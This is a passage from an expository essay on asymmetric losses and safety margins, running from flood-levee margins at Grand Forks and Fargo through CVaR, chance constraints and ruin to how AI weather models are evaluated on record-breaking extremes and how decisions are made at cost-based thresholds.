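The opposite error, forecasting too high a crest, costs much less but annoys people. In 2013 the outlook for Fargo and Moorhead, upstream, was a crest of 38 to 42 feet. Volunteers filled more than a million sandbags and contractors built several miles of emergency levees, according to MPR News' *Myriad factors led to off-base Fargo-Moorhead flood predictions* (2013). The river barely passed 33 feet, and the Daily Globe (2013) reported residents asking why Fargo had spent $2 million. By then, as the Star Tribune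 (2013) explained, the agency was calculating probabilities from six decades of spring weather, and it had put the chance of passing 38 feet at 50%, so a lower crest was just as likely.

The preparations at Fargo cost $2 million, about 1/1,800 of the damage at Grand Forks. If a flood at Fargo would have done even a tenth as much damage, and the preparations would have prevented it, they were worth the money as long as the chance of such a flood was above 1 in 180.

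### The formula for the margin

Let $a$ be the margin in feet above the forecast crest. The forecast error is the actual crest minus the forecast, with density $f$ and cumulative probability $F$. Each foot of margin costs $c$, and a failure costs $K$ however far the water rises above the top. The realised cost is $ca$ if the levee holds and $ca+K$ if it fails, so the expected cost is

$$C(a)=ca+K\,(1-F(a)).$$

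The realised cost jumps, but the expected cost is smooth, because each extra inch of levee removes only a small slice of the probability of failure. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$K f(a^*)=c.$$

The density appears here because a small addition to the levee helps only if the crest falls within that addition. In the newsvendor problem, an extra copy sells whenever demand exceeds the order, so the cumulative probability appears instead. For a bell-shaped density, the equation has two solutions, at equal distances above and below the forecast. The upper one minimises the cost, and the lower one is a local maximum. If $Kf(a)$ is below $c$ everywhere, any margin costs more than it saves.

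Suppose the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma=3$ feet, a failure costs 100, and each foot of margin costs 1. The table also shows the cost of the same margins if the true standard deviation is 4.5 feet.

| Margin in feet | Chance of failure, σ = 3 | Expected cost, σ = 3 | Chance of failure, σ = 4.5 | Expected cost, σ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 50% | 50 |
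| 2 | 25% | 27.2 | 33% | 34.8 |
| 3 | 16% | 18.9 | 25% | 28.2 |
| 6.8 | 1.2% | 8.0 | 6.5% | 13.3 |
| 9.4 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1.8% | 11.2 |
| 12 | under 0.01% | 12.0 | 0.4% | 12.4 |

The best margin is 6.8 feet if the standard deviation is 3 feet and 9.4 feet if it is 4.5 feet. A planner who assumes 3 when the true value is 4.5 incurs a loss of 13.3 instead of 11.2. One who assumes 4.5 when the true value is 3 incurs a loss of 9.5 instead of 8.0. In this example, overstating the uncertainty increases the loss less than understating it does.

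For normal errors the formula has an explicit solution,

$$a^*=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{K}{c\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}.$$

The best margin depends on the cost of failure only through the square root of a logarithm, so it grows slowly as that cost rises. Raising $K$ from 100 to 1,000 increases the best margin from 6.8 feet to 9.4, about the same effect as raising the standard deviation from 3 feet to 4.5. A city with limited time may therefore learn more by studying its record of forecast errors than by refining its estimate of what a flood would cost. This assumes that the normal curve still holds for errors of 7 or 10 feet, which few forecast records are long enough to check.

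The threshold may be uncertain too, as it was at Grand Forks, where the levees failed over a range of 1.4 feet. If the height at which a levee fails has an independent standard deviation of 2 feet, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}$, or 3.6 feet, and the best margin rises from 6.8 feet to 7.9 feet.

The calculation also assumes that the forecast is right on average. Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, reported that the Weather Service's daily forecasts, which gave single expected river levels for the next four days, tended to be too low, especially at longer lead times. A planner has to raise the forecast to correct for this bias before adding any margin.

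Setting the margin does not require an asymmetric training loss. A model trained on squared error can estimate the centre of the distribution, and its past errors can be used to estimate the spread, provided the spread is about the same from case to case. But choosing the model by its average accuracy may not give the best estimate of the risk. *Focused Information Criteria* lists the probability of exceeding a threshold as a separate target, for which the best model may differ from the one that best estimates the mean.

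The formula can also be solved for the costs that would justify a given margin. With $3.6 billion for $K$ and either reading of "about 10%", a 3-foot margin at Grand Forks was optimal only if one more foot of levee would have cost roughly $250 million. The Army Corps of Engineers had obtained $8 million of early flood-fighting money based on the February outlook. So the margin looks far too small, though nobody knew the damage figure in advance. Money also wasn't the only limit on the levees' height, since water was seeping badly through them before they failed.

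The floodwalls in Grand Forks again have three extra feet of height, according to the City of Grand Forks, but the levees are ten feet wide, so crews can add clay on top in an extreme flood. The city can therefore wait to add part of its safety margin until the forecast is more certain.

### Capping the risk instead of pricing it

Many planners would rather not put a price on a flooded city. They can instead set a chance constraint, which caps the probability of failure at some level $\varepsilon$, and choose the cheapest plan that meets it. For the stylised levee with $\sigma=3$, a 1% cap requires a margin of 7.0 feet and a 0.1% cap requires 9.3 feet.

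A cap on the probability of failure still implies a failure cost, $K=c/f(a)$, at which minimizing expected cost would give the same margin. This cost is about 113 for a 1% cap and about 890 for a 0.1% cap. Someone who says that failure costs 100 but insists on a 0.1% cap should revise one of the two numbers or justify the gap.

The two methods diverge when circumstances change. If levees became ten times cheaper, the expected-cost planner would build to 9.4 feet and cut the chance of failure to about 0.1%. The planner with a 1% cap would still build to 7.0 feet.

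Financial firms use two related measures. Value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the loss. Keeping the value at risk below a limit is the same as setting a chance constraint on losses above that limit. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, defines it in a form that suits optimisation:

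$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\inf_\theta\left[\theta+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}E\big[(L-\theta)^+\big]\right].$$

For the ten airport trips, with travel time as the loss and $\alpha=0.8$, the value at risk is 65 minutes. The CVaR is 90 minutes, the average of the two longest trips. If the longest trip had taken 200 minutes instead of 100, the value at risk would still be 65, but the CVaR would be 140. CVaR therefore reflects how bad the worst cases are, so people often recommend it where those cases matter most.

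That advantage disappears when the loss records only whether a failure happened. Let $L$ be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is no more than $1-\alpha$, the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases include every failure, and their average loss is $p/(1-\alpha)$. If $p$ is larger, every one of those cases is a failure and the average is 1. So

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min\left(1,\frac{p}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

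At $\alpha=0.95$, failure probabilities of 1% and 2% give CVaRs of 0.2 and 0.4. Minimising CVaR amounts to minimising the probability of failure as long as that probability is below 5%. At 5% CVaR reaches its maximum of 1, so a design that fails 5% of the time scores the same as one that fails 50% of the time.

Holland calls this "criterion collapse": a plan that is best on one measure is also best on another. The CVaR case comes from Zhai and colleagues (2021). Holland shows that, when the loss is zero-one, the collapse extends to a wide range of measures, including quantiles of the loss. The simplest case is the average of any fixed function $g$ of the loss, which equals $g(0)+p\,(g(1)-g(0))$. However steeply $g$ penalises a failure, a model can change only the failure probability $p$.

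An engineer who puts a pass/fail loss into a tail-sensitive objective therefore gains nothing over counting failures. In practice, classifiers train on a smooth stand-in for the zero-one loss, because a count of errors provides no useful gradient. Holland finds conditions under which some tail-sensitive objectives, including one that averages an exponential of the loss, offer no gain over counting errors even with a smooth stand-in. The results cover only binary classification with one family of stand-ins, and Holland leaves asymmetric ones to future work.

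CVaR gives a different result only if the loss records more than pass or fail, which could be the depth of water in the streets or the cost of the margin. In the levee example, the CVaR of the total cost is $ca+K\min(1,p/(1-\alpha))$. As long as $p$ stays below $1-\alpha$, this is the expected cost with $K$ replaced by $K/(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=0.95$, the planner acts as if failure cost 2,000 instead of 100, and builds to 10.0 feet. The planner could get the same extra caution by minimizing expected cost with $K$ raised to 2,000.

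### When failure ends the sequence

Claim 3, that expected cost is the wrong criterion, is more plausible when nobody can recover from the failure. It is less plausible for Grand Forks, which rebuilt, or for a traveller who misses a flight and can take another.

The usual illustration is a small risk that someone takes many times. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance of ruin within 1,000 attempts is

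$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

This assumes that each attempt fails independently of the others. If the 0.1% is instead the chance that a design has a fatal flaw that would show on the first attempt, 1,000 attempts carry the same 0.1% risk as one.

Defenders of expected utility, the theory that one should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted value, can reply that the example only shows the danger of planning one attempt at a time. Suppose someone has 1,000 rounds to play. A safe option pays 1 per round. A risky option pays 1.1 but carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, which forfeits the payment for that round and all later ones. In a single round, the risky option is worth $0.999\times1.1$, or about 1.099, so it looks better. But choosing it every round yields about 695 on average, compared with 1,000 for always playing safe.

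Ruin in the first round forfeits nearly 1,000 rounds of future income, which the one-round calculation left out. When that loss is counted, the best plan is to play safe for 905 rounds and take the risk only in the last 95, when little future income remains to be lost. This plan yields about 1,005. Maximising expected value over the whole sequence therefore produces most of the caution demanded in the objection, without a special rule about ruin.

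A chance constraint has the same problem. Capping the risk of failure at 0.1% per decision still permits the 63% total risk in the illustration. Keeping the total below 1% over 1,000 decisions would require a cap of about 1 in 100,000 on each, so whoever sets the cap also has to plan over the whole sequence.

The reply holds only if the loss assigned to ruin is finite. If it is infinite, every plan with any chance of ruin has an infinite expected loss, and the calculation can't rank those plans. Cressie, who favours using expected loss for environmental decisions, accepts that the expected loss has to exist before anyone can minimise it, and that its existence depends on both the losses and the probabilities. But a zero-risk rule also fails when the loss is infinite, because under a normal distribution no levee is high enough to remove all risk.

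A hard limit makes more sense when many people share the same safety margin. If a thousand firms each take a 0.1% risk of a disaster that would affect everyone, each firm bears only a small part of the potential loss. A regulator could charge each firm for the full expected harm, but a bankrupt firm can't pay for a destroyed city, and a limit set in advance doesn't depend on collecting money afterwards. A regulator who minimizes expected cost could choose such a limit, so this argument supports hard limits on firms but doesn't challenge expected cost as the underlying criterion.

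Uncertainty in the probabilities is a better argument for claim 3. An optimiser accepts a risk when the estimated probability is low enough, so it tends to choose plans whose danger it has underestimated. A chance constraint has the same weakness because it uses the same estimate. A physical limit, such as a maximum load or a minimum distance, needs a probability only when someone sets it, and an inspector can then check compliance directly. Control engineers likewise keep margins against errors in their models. However, a fixed limit sometimes forbids safe plans.

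### Limits that are only conventions

The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi objected to thinking in thresholds at all. Manufacturers usually accept a part if its dimensions fall inside the specification limits and reject it otherwise, as if quality collapsed at the limit. Taguchi argued that engineers choose those limits, while customers lose a little quality with every departure from the target. He modelled the loss as

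$$L=k(y-m)^2,$$

where $y$ is the actual size, $m$ is the target and $k$ is a constant.

Suppose a shaft should be 10 mm wide, the limits are 0.05 mm either side, and a part exactly at the limit causes a loss of 20. Then $k$ is 8,000. A part 0.049 mm off target causes a loss of 19.2, and one 0.051 mm off causes a loss of 20.8. No customer could tell these parts apart, but the pass/fail view assigns them losses of 0 and 20.

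Where Taguchi is right, the second premise of the argument against symmetric losses is false. His loss is symmetric squared error, so a factory should aim for the target and reduce variation. A safety margin inside the limit would move the average part away from the target and make the product worse.

Flood records contain both conventional and physical limits. The official flood stage at East Grand Forks was 28 feet, a level at which the city begins certain precautions. In Grand Forks, behind its levees, damage began only far above that level. The flood stage is a convention, so a forecaster who treated it as a point of abrupt failure would be mistaken. The top of a levee is a physical limit, and damage was sudden once the water passed it.

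A limit set by convention can still create an abrupt loss for the person who has to obey it. An airline chooses when to close the gate, and nothing physical happens to the aircraft at that minute, but a traveller who arrives after it misses the flight. A useful check is to identify who bears the loss and how much larger it is just beyond the limit than just inside it.

If nobody knows whether the damage would be abrupt or gradual, the planner can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose the damage from the stylised levee rose by 10 for each foot of water above the top, instead of jumping by 100. The best margin would then be 3.8 feet, with an expected cost of 5.3. Building to 6.8 feet, the best margin for abrupt damage, would raise that cost to 6.9. If the damage were in fact abrupt, building to only 3.8 feet would raise the expected cost from 8.0 to 13.8. Wrongly assuming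 abrupt damage therefore adds about 1.7 to the expected cost, while wrongly assuming gradual damage adds nearly 6. A more expensive margin or a smaller jump would narrow this gap and could reverse it.

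## Testing what the model knows about rare, extreme outcomes

The margins in the previous section all depend on the probability of an outcome far from the forecast. A planner who takes that probability from a model needs to know whether symmetric training has left the model without information about the tail (rare, extreme outcomes), as claim 2 states.

### How little a tail error adds to the loss

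Suppose an extreme event has a true probability of 1% and the model gives it 0.2%, with everything else right. The expected log loss rises by

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.002}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.998}\approx 0.008$$

nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Forecasting a 43.6% chance of heads for a fair coin would add as much. But a fivefold understatement can change a decision. If a precaution costs 1 and an unprotected event costs 300, the precaution pays whenever the probability is above 1 in 300, or 0.33%. A user who relies on the model's 0.2% skips it and faces an expected cost of 3 instead of 1.

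The signal gets weaker as the event gets rarer. For a small probability $p$, a fivefold understatement adds about $0.81p$ to the expected log loss, which is 0.00008 nats at 1 in 10,000. A fivefold overstatement adds about $2.4p$, so cross-entropy penalises overstating a rare risk about three times as heavily as understating it by the same factor. The Brier score is even less sensitive to understatement. Understating the 1% event fivefold raises the expected Brier score by 0.6%, compared with 15% for the log loss on the same yes/no event.

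Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training would eventually correct the error even from a weak signal. With limited data and capacity, however, small improvements to common forecasts can reduce the average loss more than a large improvement to a rare one.

### Why testing only on disasters misleads

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that testing a model only on cases where the outcome was extreme rewards exaggeration. If people judge forecasters only after catastrophes, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy.

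In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part $\mu$, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. A "perfect" forecaster knows $\mu$ and reports it, while an "extremist" reports $\mu+2.5$. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

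The reversal happens because extreme outcomes are usually partly due to luck. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages only 0.67, because the rest was unpredictable. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias in a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager reviews only such days, even calibrated forecasts seem too low.

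The dilemma also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four seemed worse at forecasting the current quarter than at forecasting a year ahead.

Multiplying each case's score by the severity of its outcome has a similar effect. If a disaster has a true probability of 1% and its log loss counts ten times as much, the forecast that minimises the expected score is $0.1/(0.1+0.99)$, or about 9%. But selecting cases by the forecast is safe. An evaluator can take every day on which the model gave at least a 20% chance of flooding and count how many of them had floods.

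### Threshold-weighted scores

To emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration, an evaluator can keep every case and give more weight to part of the forecast distribution. The usual starting point is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for the outcome falling at or below every possible threshold $z$. The weighted version is

$$\mathrm{wCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

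where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below $z$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the actual outcome $y$ is at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. Setting $w(z)=1$ above a threshold $r$ and 0 below it restricts the score to the upper tail. The weight depends on $z$ and never on what happened, so the score remains proper.

The ten airport trips show the difference. With $r=70$ minutes, three forecasts of the next trip get these average scores, where lower is better:

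| Forecast | All ten trips | Only the two trips over 70 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The ten recorded times, equally likely | 3.4 | 14.6 |
| No chance of more than 70 minutes | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Certainly 100 minutes | 26.0 | 10.0 |

The alarmist forecast wins on the two long trips alone and loses badly over all ten.

The honest forecast beats the one without a tail by only 0.6, and only if the record includes the long trips. On each of the eight ordinary trips, the forecast without a tail scores 0 and the honest one 0.6. Lerch and colleagues found this problem in samples of 100. When no observation exceeds the threshold, the forecast with the lighter tail gets the better score, whether or not it is right. They also found that weighted scores were not consistently better than unweighted ones at identifying the better forecast. When one of two candidate distributions is true, the likelihood-ratio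 test is the most powerful way to tell them apart, and it uses the unweighted log score.

Weighted scores for point forecasts can penalise misses and false alarms in a ratio that nobody chose. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examine a threshold-weighted squared error that is consistent with forecasting the mean. If the forecast is one degree below the threshold and the outcome is one degree above, the penalty is 1. If the forecast is one degree above and the outcome is one degree below, the penalty is 3. The score therefore penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equal miss, whereas a flood planner would want the miss penalised more heavily.

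Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove more generally that a nearly perfect expected score does not guarantee that a forecast has the right kind of tail. Take a true distribution $G$ and a distribution $F$ with a heavier tail, and let the forecast be the mixture $(1-\lambda)G+\lambda F$. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the expected score approaches the best possible under any proper scoring rule. But for any $\lambda$ above zero, the forecast overstates the probability of extreme outcomes by a factor that grows without limit as the outcomes become more extreme.

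Understating the chance of an extreme outcome can be just as hard to detect. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution 99.9% of the time and a heavy-tailed Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom the other 0.1%. A forecaster who reports only the normal distribution increases their average log loss by less than 0.001 nats, but understates the chance of an outcome above 6 by a factor of about 4,700.

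The theorem is about the limiting shape of the tail, beyond any particular value. A city usually needs the probability that the river will pass one known height, and ordinary scores can assess that if there are enough cases. Brehmer and Strokorb say that high quantiles and expected shortfall (CVaR) are easier to assess. The theorem matters most to people who extrapolate past every recorded outcome. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same warning about modern prediction models, and adds that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

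### Squared error and blurred storms

AI weather forecasting provides the best evidence on claim 2, because the models make many forecasts that can be benchmarked against those of physics-based models. Most of the AI models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

Many of them minimise squared error, which gives a misplaced storm a "double penalty", once where it was predicted and once where it struck. Suppose a storm will add 30 metres per second to the wind in one of four equally likely map squares. Predicting the full storm in one square gives an expected total squared error of 1,350. Predicting no storm gives 900, and adding 7.5 metres per second to all four squares gives 675. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error therefore spreads a weak increase over the whole area and never shows a dangerous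 wind.

The same thing happens to patterns of any size. Let $A$ be the amplitude of the forecast pattern at one spatial scale, $B$ the actual amplitude and $\rho$ the correlation between the patterns. The squared error is proportional to

$$A^2+B^2-2\rho AB=(A-B)^2+2AB(1-\rho).$$

The first term on the right measures error in amplitude, and the second measures poor alignment. A model can reduce the second term by predicting weaker variation. The loss is lowest when $A=\rho B$, so if the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast shows half the real variation.

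*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) changed the loss to separate these two parts and used it to fine-tune GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. The finest detail the model could effectively represent went from 1,250 km to 160 km, and its forecasts of cyclone strength and extreme surface winds also improved. Because the fine-tuning started from an existing model, this is good evidence that squared error had weakened the extremes in its output. But a blurred output doesn't prove that the model lacked the information, because the mean of an accurate distribution is also blurred.

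### Record-breaking weather

The most prominent evidence against AI models on extremes comes from *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2025. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same map square and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, which each issue a single forecast, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

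Across all the data, two of the three AI models forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, the exception being Pangu-Weather, and all three forecast wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES had lower errors at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on the models' forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data.

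Even ideal forecasts would show part of this pattern. In the forecaster's-dilemma simulation, the perfect forecast falls short of an outcome $y$ by $2y/3$ on average, so the shortfall also grows linearly with $y$. The gap between HRES and the AI models is therefore more informative than the linear trend.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this gap comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. A model trained on squared error estimates the mean of the possible weather, while HRES simulates one way the weather could develop. This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, since averages are rarely extreme.

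It doesn't fully explain their larger errors. In the storm example, the smeared forecast is 22.5 too low in the square the storm hits, a squared error of 506. The sharp forecast is right one time in four and 30 too low otherwise, an average squared error of 675. So with equal information, the smeared forecast has the lower squared error even where the extreme occurs. HRES must either have had more information about the coming records or have been biased towards extreme values.

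There is some evidence for a lean. Wessel and colleagues found that when a heat record occurred, HRES had usually forecast a higher temperature than the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. HRES also had a much lower error on records than that average, so a similar gap appears even when neither forecast comes from an AI model.

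Biegert and colleagues, one of whom was lead author on the study of record-breaking events, then tested three AI models and HRES against the same observations, using forecasts from 708 start times in 2022. HRES tended to do better when they scored only the records that occurred, but the AI models generally did better on weighted scores that covered all cases. The AI models' errors were mostly misses, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

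They also split each score into miscalibration, which relabelling the forecasts could remove, and discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts distinguish one case from another. The models differed mainly in miscalibration. This is evidence against claim 2, because it suggests that the AI models' forecasts contained information about the extremes that a later step could recover. But they fitted the relabelling to the same data they used for scoring, so a forecaster working in real time would recover less.

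Checking all the models against the same observations, as the later study did, is the fairer test of how much information their forecasts contain about records. The earlier study found HRES better at separating records from other cases, which would suggest that its forecasts contained more of this information, but its main comparison checked HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis and the AI models against ERA5.

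The gap also narrows when averages are compared with averages. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models*, a study of the storms that hit the UK in February 2020, compared GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with the mean of the physics-based ensemble. The AI models forecast surface winds about as well or better, but both kinds underestimated the storms, particularly more than five to seven days ahead.

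### Models trained to forecast a distribution

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, so evaluators don't have to judge them by an average. Wessel and colleagues tested two such models on heat that occurred over land in 2022. WeatherNext 2 minimises the CRPS, and WeatherGen uses diffusion, which generates possible weather by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They compared both with ECMWF's ensemble, with and without a standard statistical correction. In the results for record heat below, the first two columns of figures are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

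| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics ensemble | Records observed ÷ records forecast | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw physics ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Corrected physics ensemble | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | about 0.97 | 9–17% |

The last column covers only records that happened, so it favours forecasts that exaggerate. The corrected physics ensemble matches the AI models in that column, but it forecasts about 39% more records than occur.

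WeatherNext 2 is evidence against claim 2. Its training loss, the CRPS, contains no costs and gives no extra weight to extremes, yet the model's probabilities for record heat were almost exactly right on average.

This result covers one variable in one year, and it depends partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records forecast three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 again did better than the raw physics ensemble on records, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the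 physics ensemble.

Results for tropical cyclones are less favourable. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones. FGN, the research name for WeatherNext 2, forecast storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But it underestimated peak winds, as did GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen.

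Average scores did not show this weakness. In the tests on 2021–2023 storms, GenCast had a CRPS around cyclones about 3–5% lower (better) than that of FourCastNet 3, a model trained on the CRPS, but it underestimated peak winds by more at shorter lead times.

### Separating the loss from the data

The forecast cyclone winds may be too weak because of the training data. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that the AI models' storm intensities stayed close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on ECMWF's operational analysis. Training with a proper scoring rule fits a model to the distribution in its data, so if the recorded winds are too weak, even a model that learned that distribution perfectly would forecast weak winds.

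A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training record contains no example. To imitate one, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained versions of the model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and others with the stronger cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) removed, either worldwide or from one ocean basin. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

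All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather. The version trained without strong cyclones from any region could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, while versions trained on strong storms in one region showed some ability to forecast them in another. Only the training data differed between versions, so the loss cannot explain the failure. Weighting strong cyclones more heavily would not have helped, because the failing version's training data contained none.

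A "record-breaking" event may be new only to its region or new to the whole planet. A temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on global data has examples of that heat to learn from. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, distinguishes this transfer between regions from extrapolation to events that appear nowhere in the training data. Good forecasts of local heat records are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would forecast events new to the whole planet.

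The remedy depends on the cause. If the forecast is a blurred average, a probabilistic loss or a recalibration step can help. If the training data lacks examples of extremes, someone has to add them or build knowledge of the physics into the model. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists proposed improvements that include adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining AI with physics-based models.

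### A test procedure

Evaluators should choose the threshold and the observations before looking at the model's results. The threshold should be one at which somebody would act differently, and the observations should be independent of the training data where possible, as weather station readings partly are.

The next test is calibration, which compares the sum of the model's probabilities of passing the threshold over all cases with the number of times it happened. The comparison is also needed within groups of similar forecasts, because understatement on dangerous days can cancel overstatement on safe ones in the total. With $N$ observed events, the ratio of observed to forecast events is uncertain by about $2/\sqrt{N}$, so measuring it to within 20% takes about 100 events. At a rate of 1%, that means 10,000 independent cases.

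Calibration isn't enough. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance every day is calibrated if the event happens on 1% of days, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to prepare for. The third step is therefore a backtest that measures decision cost. It replays past cases, works out which action each forecast would have led to, and adds up the costs.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents the whole loss. Out of 10,000 cases, a calibrated model gives 1,000 an 8% risk and the other 9,000 a risk of about 0.2%. The event occurs in 80 cases in the first group and 20 in the second. The table compares the total cost of using the model with the total cost of using simpler rules, and of using the same model with every probability divided by five.

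| Rule | Total cost if an event costs 300 | Total cost if an event costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Always protect | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Calibrated model | 7,000 | 1,600 |
| Same model, probabilities five times too low | 7,000 | 3,000 |

Calibration errors matter when they move a forecast across the threshold at which the decision changes. When an event costs 300, protection is worthwhile above a risk of 0.33%. Understating the risk does no harm here, because the high-risk cases still have a stated risk of 1.6%. When an event costs 30, protection is worthwhile only above 3.3%. The understated forecasts then never lead to protection, so the model is worth no more than having no model.

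A backtest total can depend on very few events. In the first column, 20 unprotected events account for 6,000 of the calibrated model's total cost of 7,000. Chance alone would typically change the number of such events by four or five, which would change the cost by about 1,300. The same replay works for deciding how much margin to add, rather than whether to act, if it uses the margins from the previous section.

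The last step is to check whether the sample could have revealed a serious error. Suppose the model predicts a 0.2% risk in every case, but the true risk is 1%. If the true risk were 0.2%, the test in each row below would have about a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting the model.

| Independent cases | Reject the model if at least this many events occur | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 58% |
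| 500 | 4 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 93% |

Often the record contains no failures. If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when $np=\ln 20$, which is about 3. So if $n$ trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1%. The same arithmetic applies when sampling a language model's outputs to find a rare failure.

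The bound gives the number of clean trials needed to justify skipping a precaution on that evidence alone. This requires showing that the risk is below $C/L$, the precaution's cost divided by the loss it prevents, which takes about $3L/C$ trials. For the fire alarm in the house worth 3,000,000 kroner, that means 4,500 cases in which the alarm stayed silent and there was no fire. For the Fargo flood preparations, which were worthwhile above a risk of 1 in 180, it means 540 clean springs. Showing that aviation meets its target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take 3 billion clean hours.

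These figures assume that trials are independent, but weather records are not. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring map squares on several days, so the 162,751 heat records of 2020 represent far fewer separate events. Pooling ten years of records from 54 rivers would give the 540 springs needed, but fewer than 540 independent trials, because a single wet spring can flood many of the rivers at once.

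## Choosing between a weighted training loss and a separate decision rule

An engineer who knows that misses cost more than false alarms can either put those costs into the training loss or leave the loss alone and apply the costs when somebody acts on the prediction. Decision theory supports the second approach, in which a model learns the probabilities with a proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy and each user then applies their own costs.

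### The yes/no threshold

Let $p$ be the probability of an event, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average, and doing nothing costs $p\,c_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when

$$p>p^*=\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If both errors are equally costly, the threshold is 50%. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. A doctor should then follow up a patient with a 2% chance of pneumonia, even though the patient almost certainly doesn't have it.

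Correct decisions often cost something too. *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formula, in which the cost of each error is the extra cost of the wrong choice over the right one. For a precaution that costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, a false alarm costs an extra $C$ and a miss costs an extra $L-C$. The threshold is then $C/L$, as in the earlier weather and flood examples.

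The threshold can also differ from case to case. One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to lend. If a loan earns 500 when the borrower repays and loses 4,500 when the borrower defaults, the bank should refuse it if the probability of default is above 500/5,000, or 10%. If another loan would earn the same but lose 9,500, the threshold is 5%, and the bank can use the same model of default for both loans.

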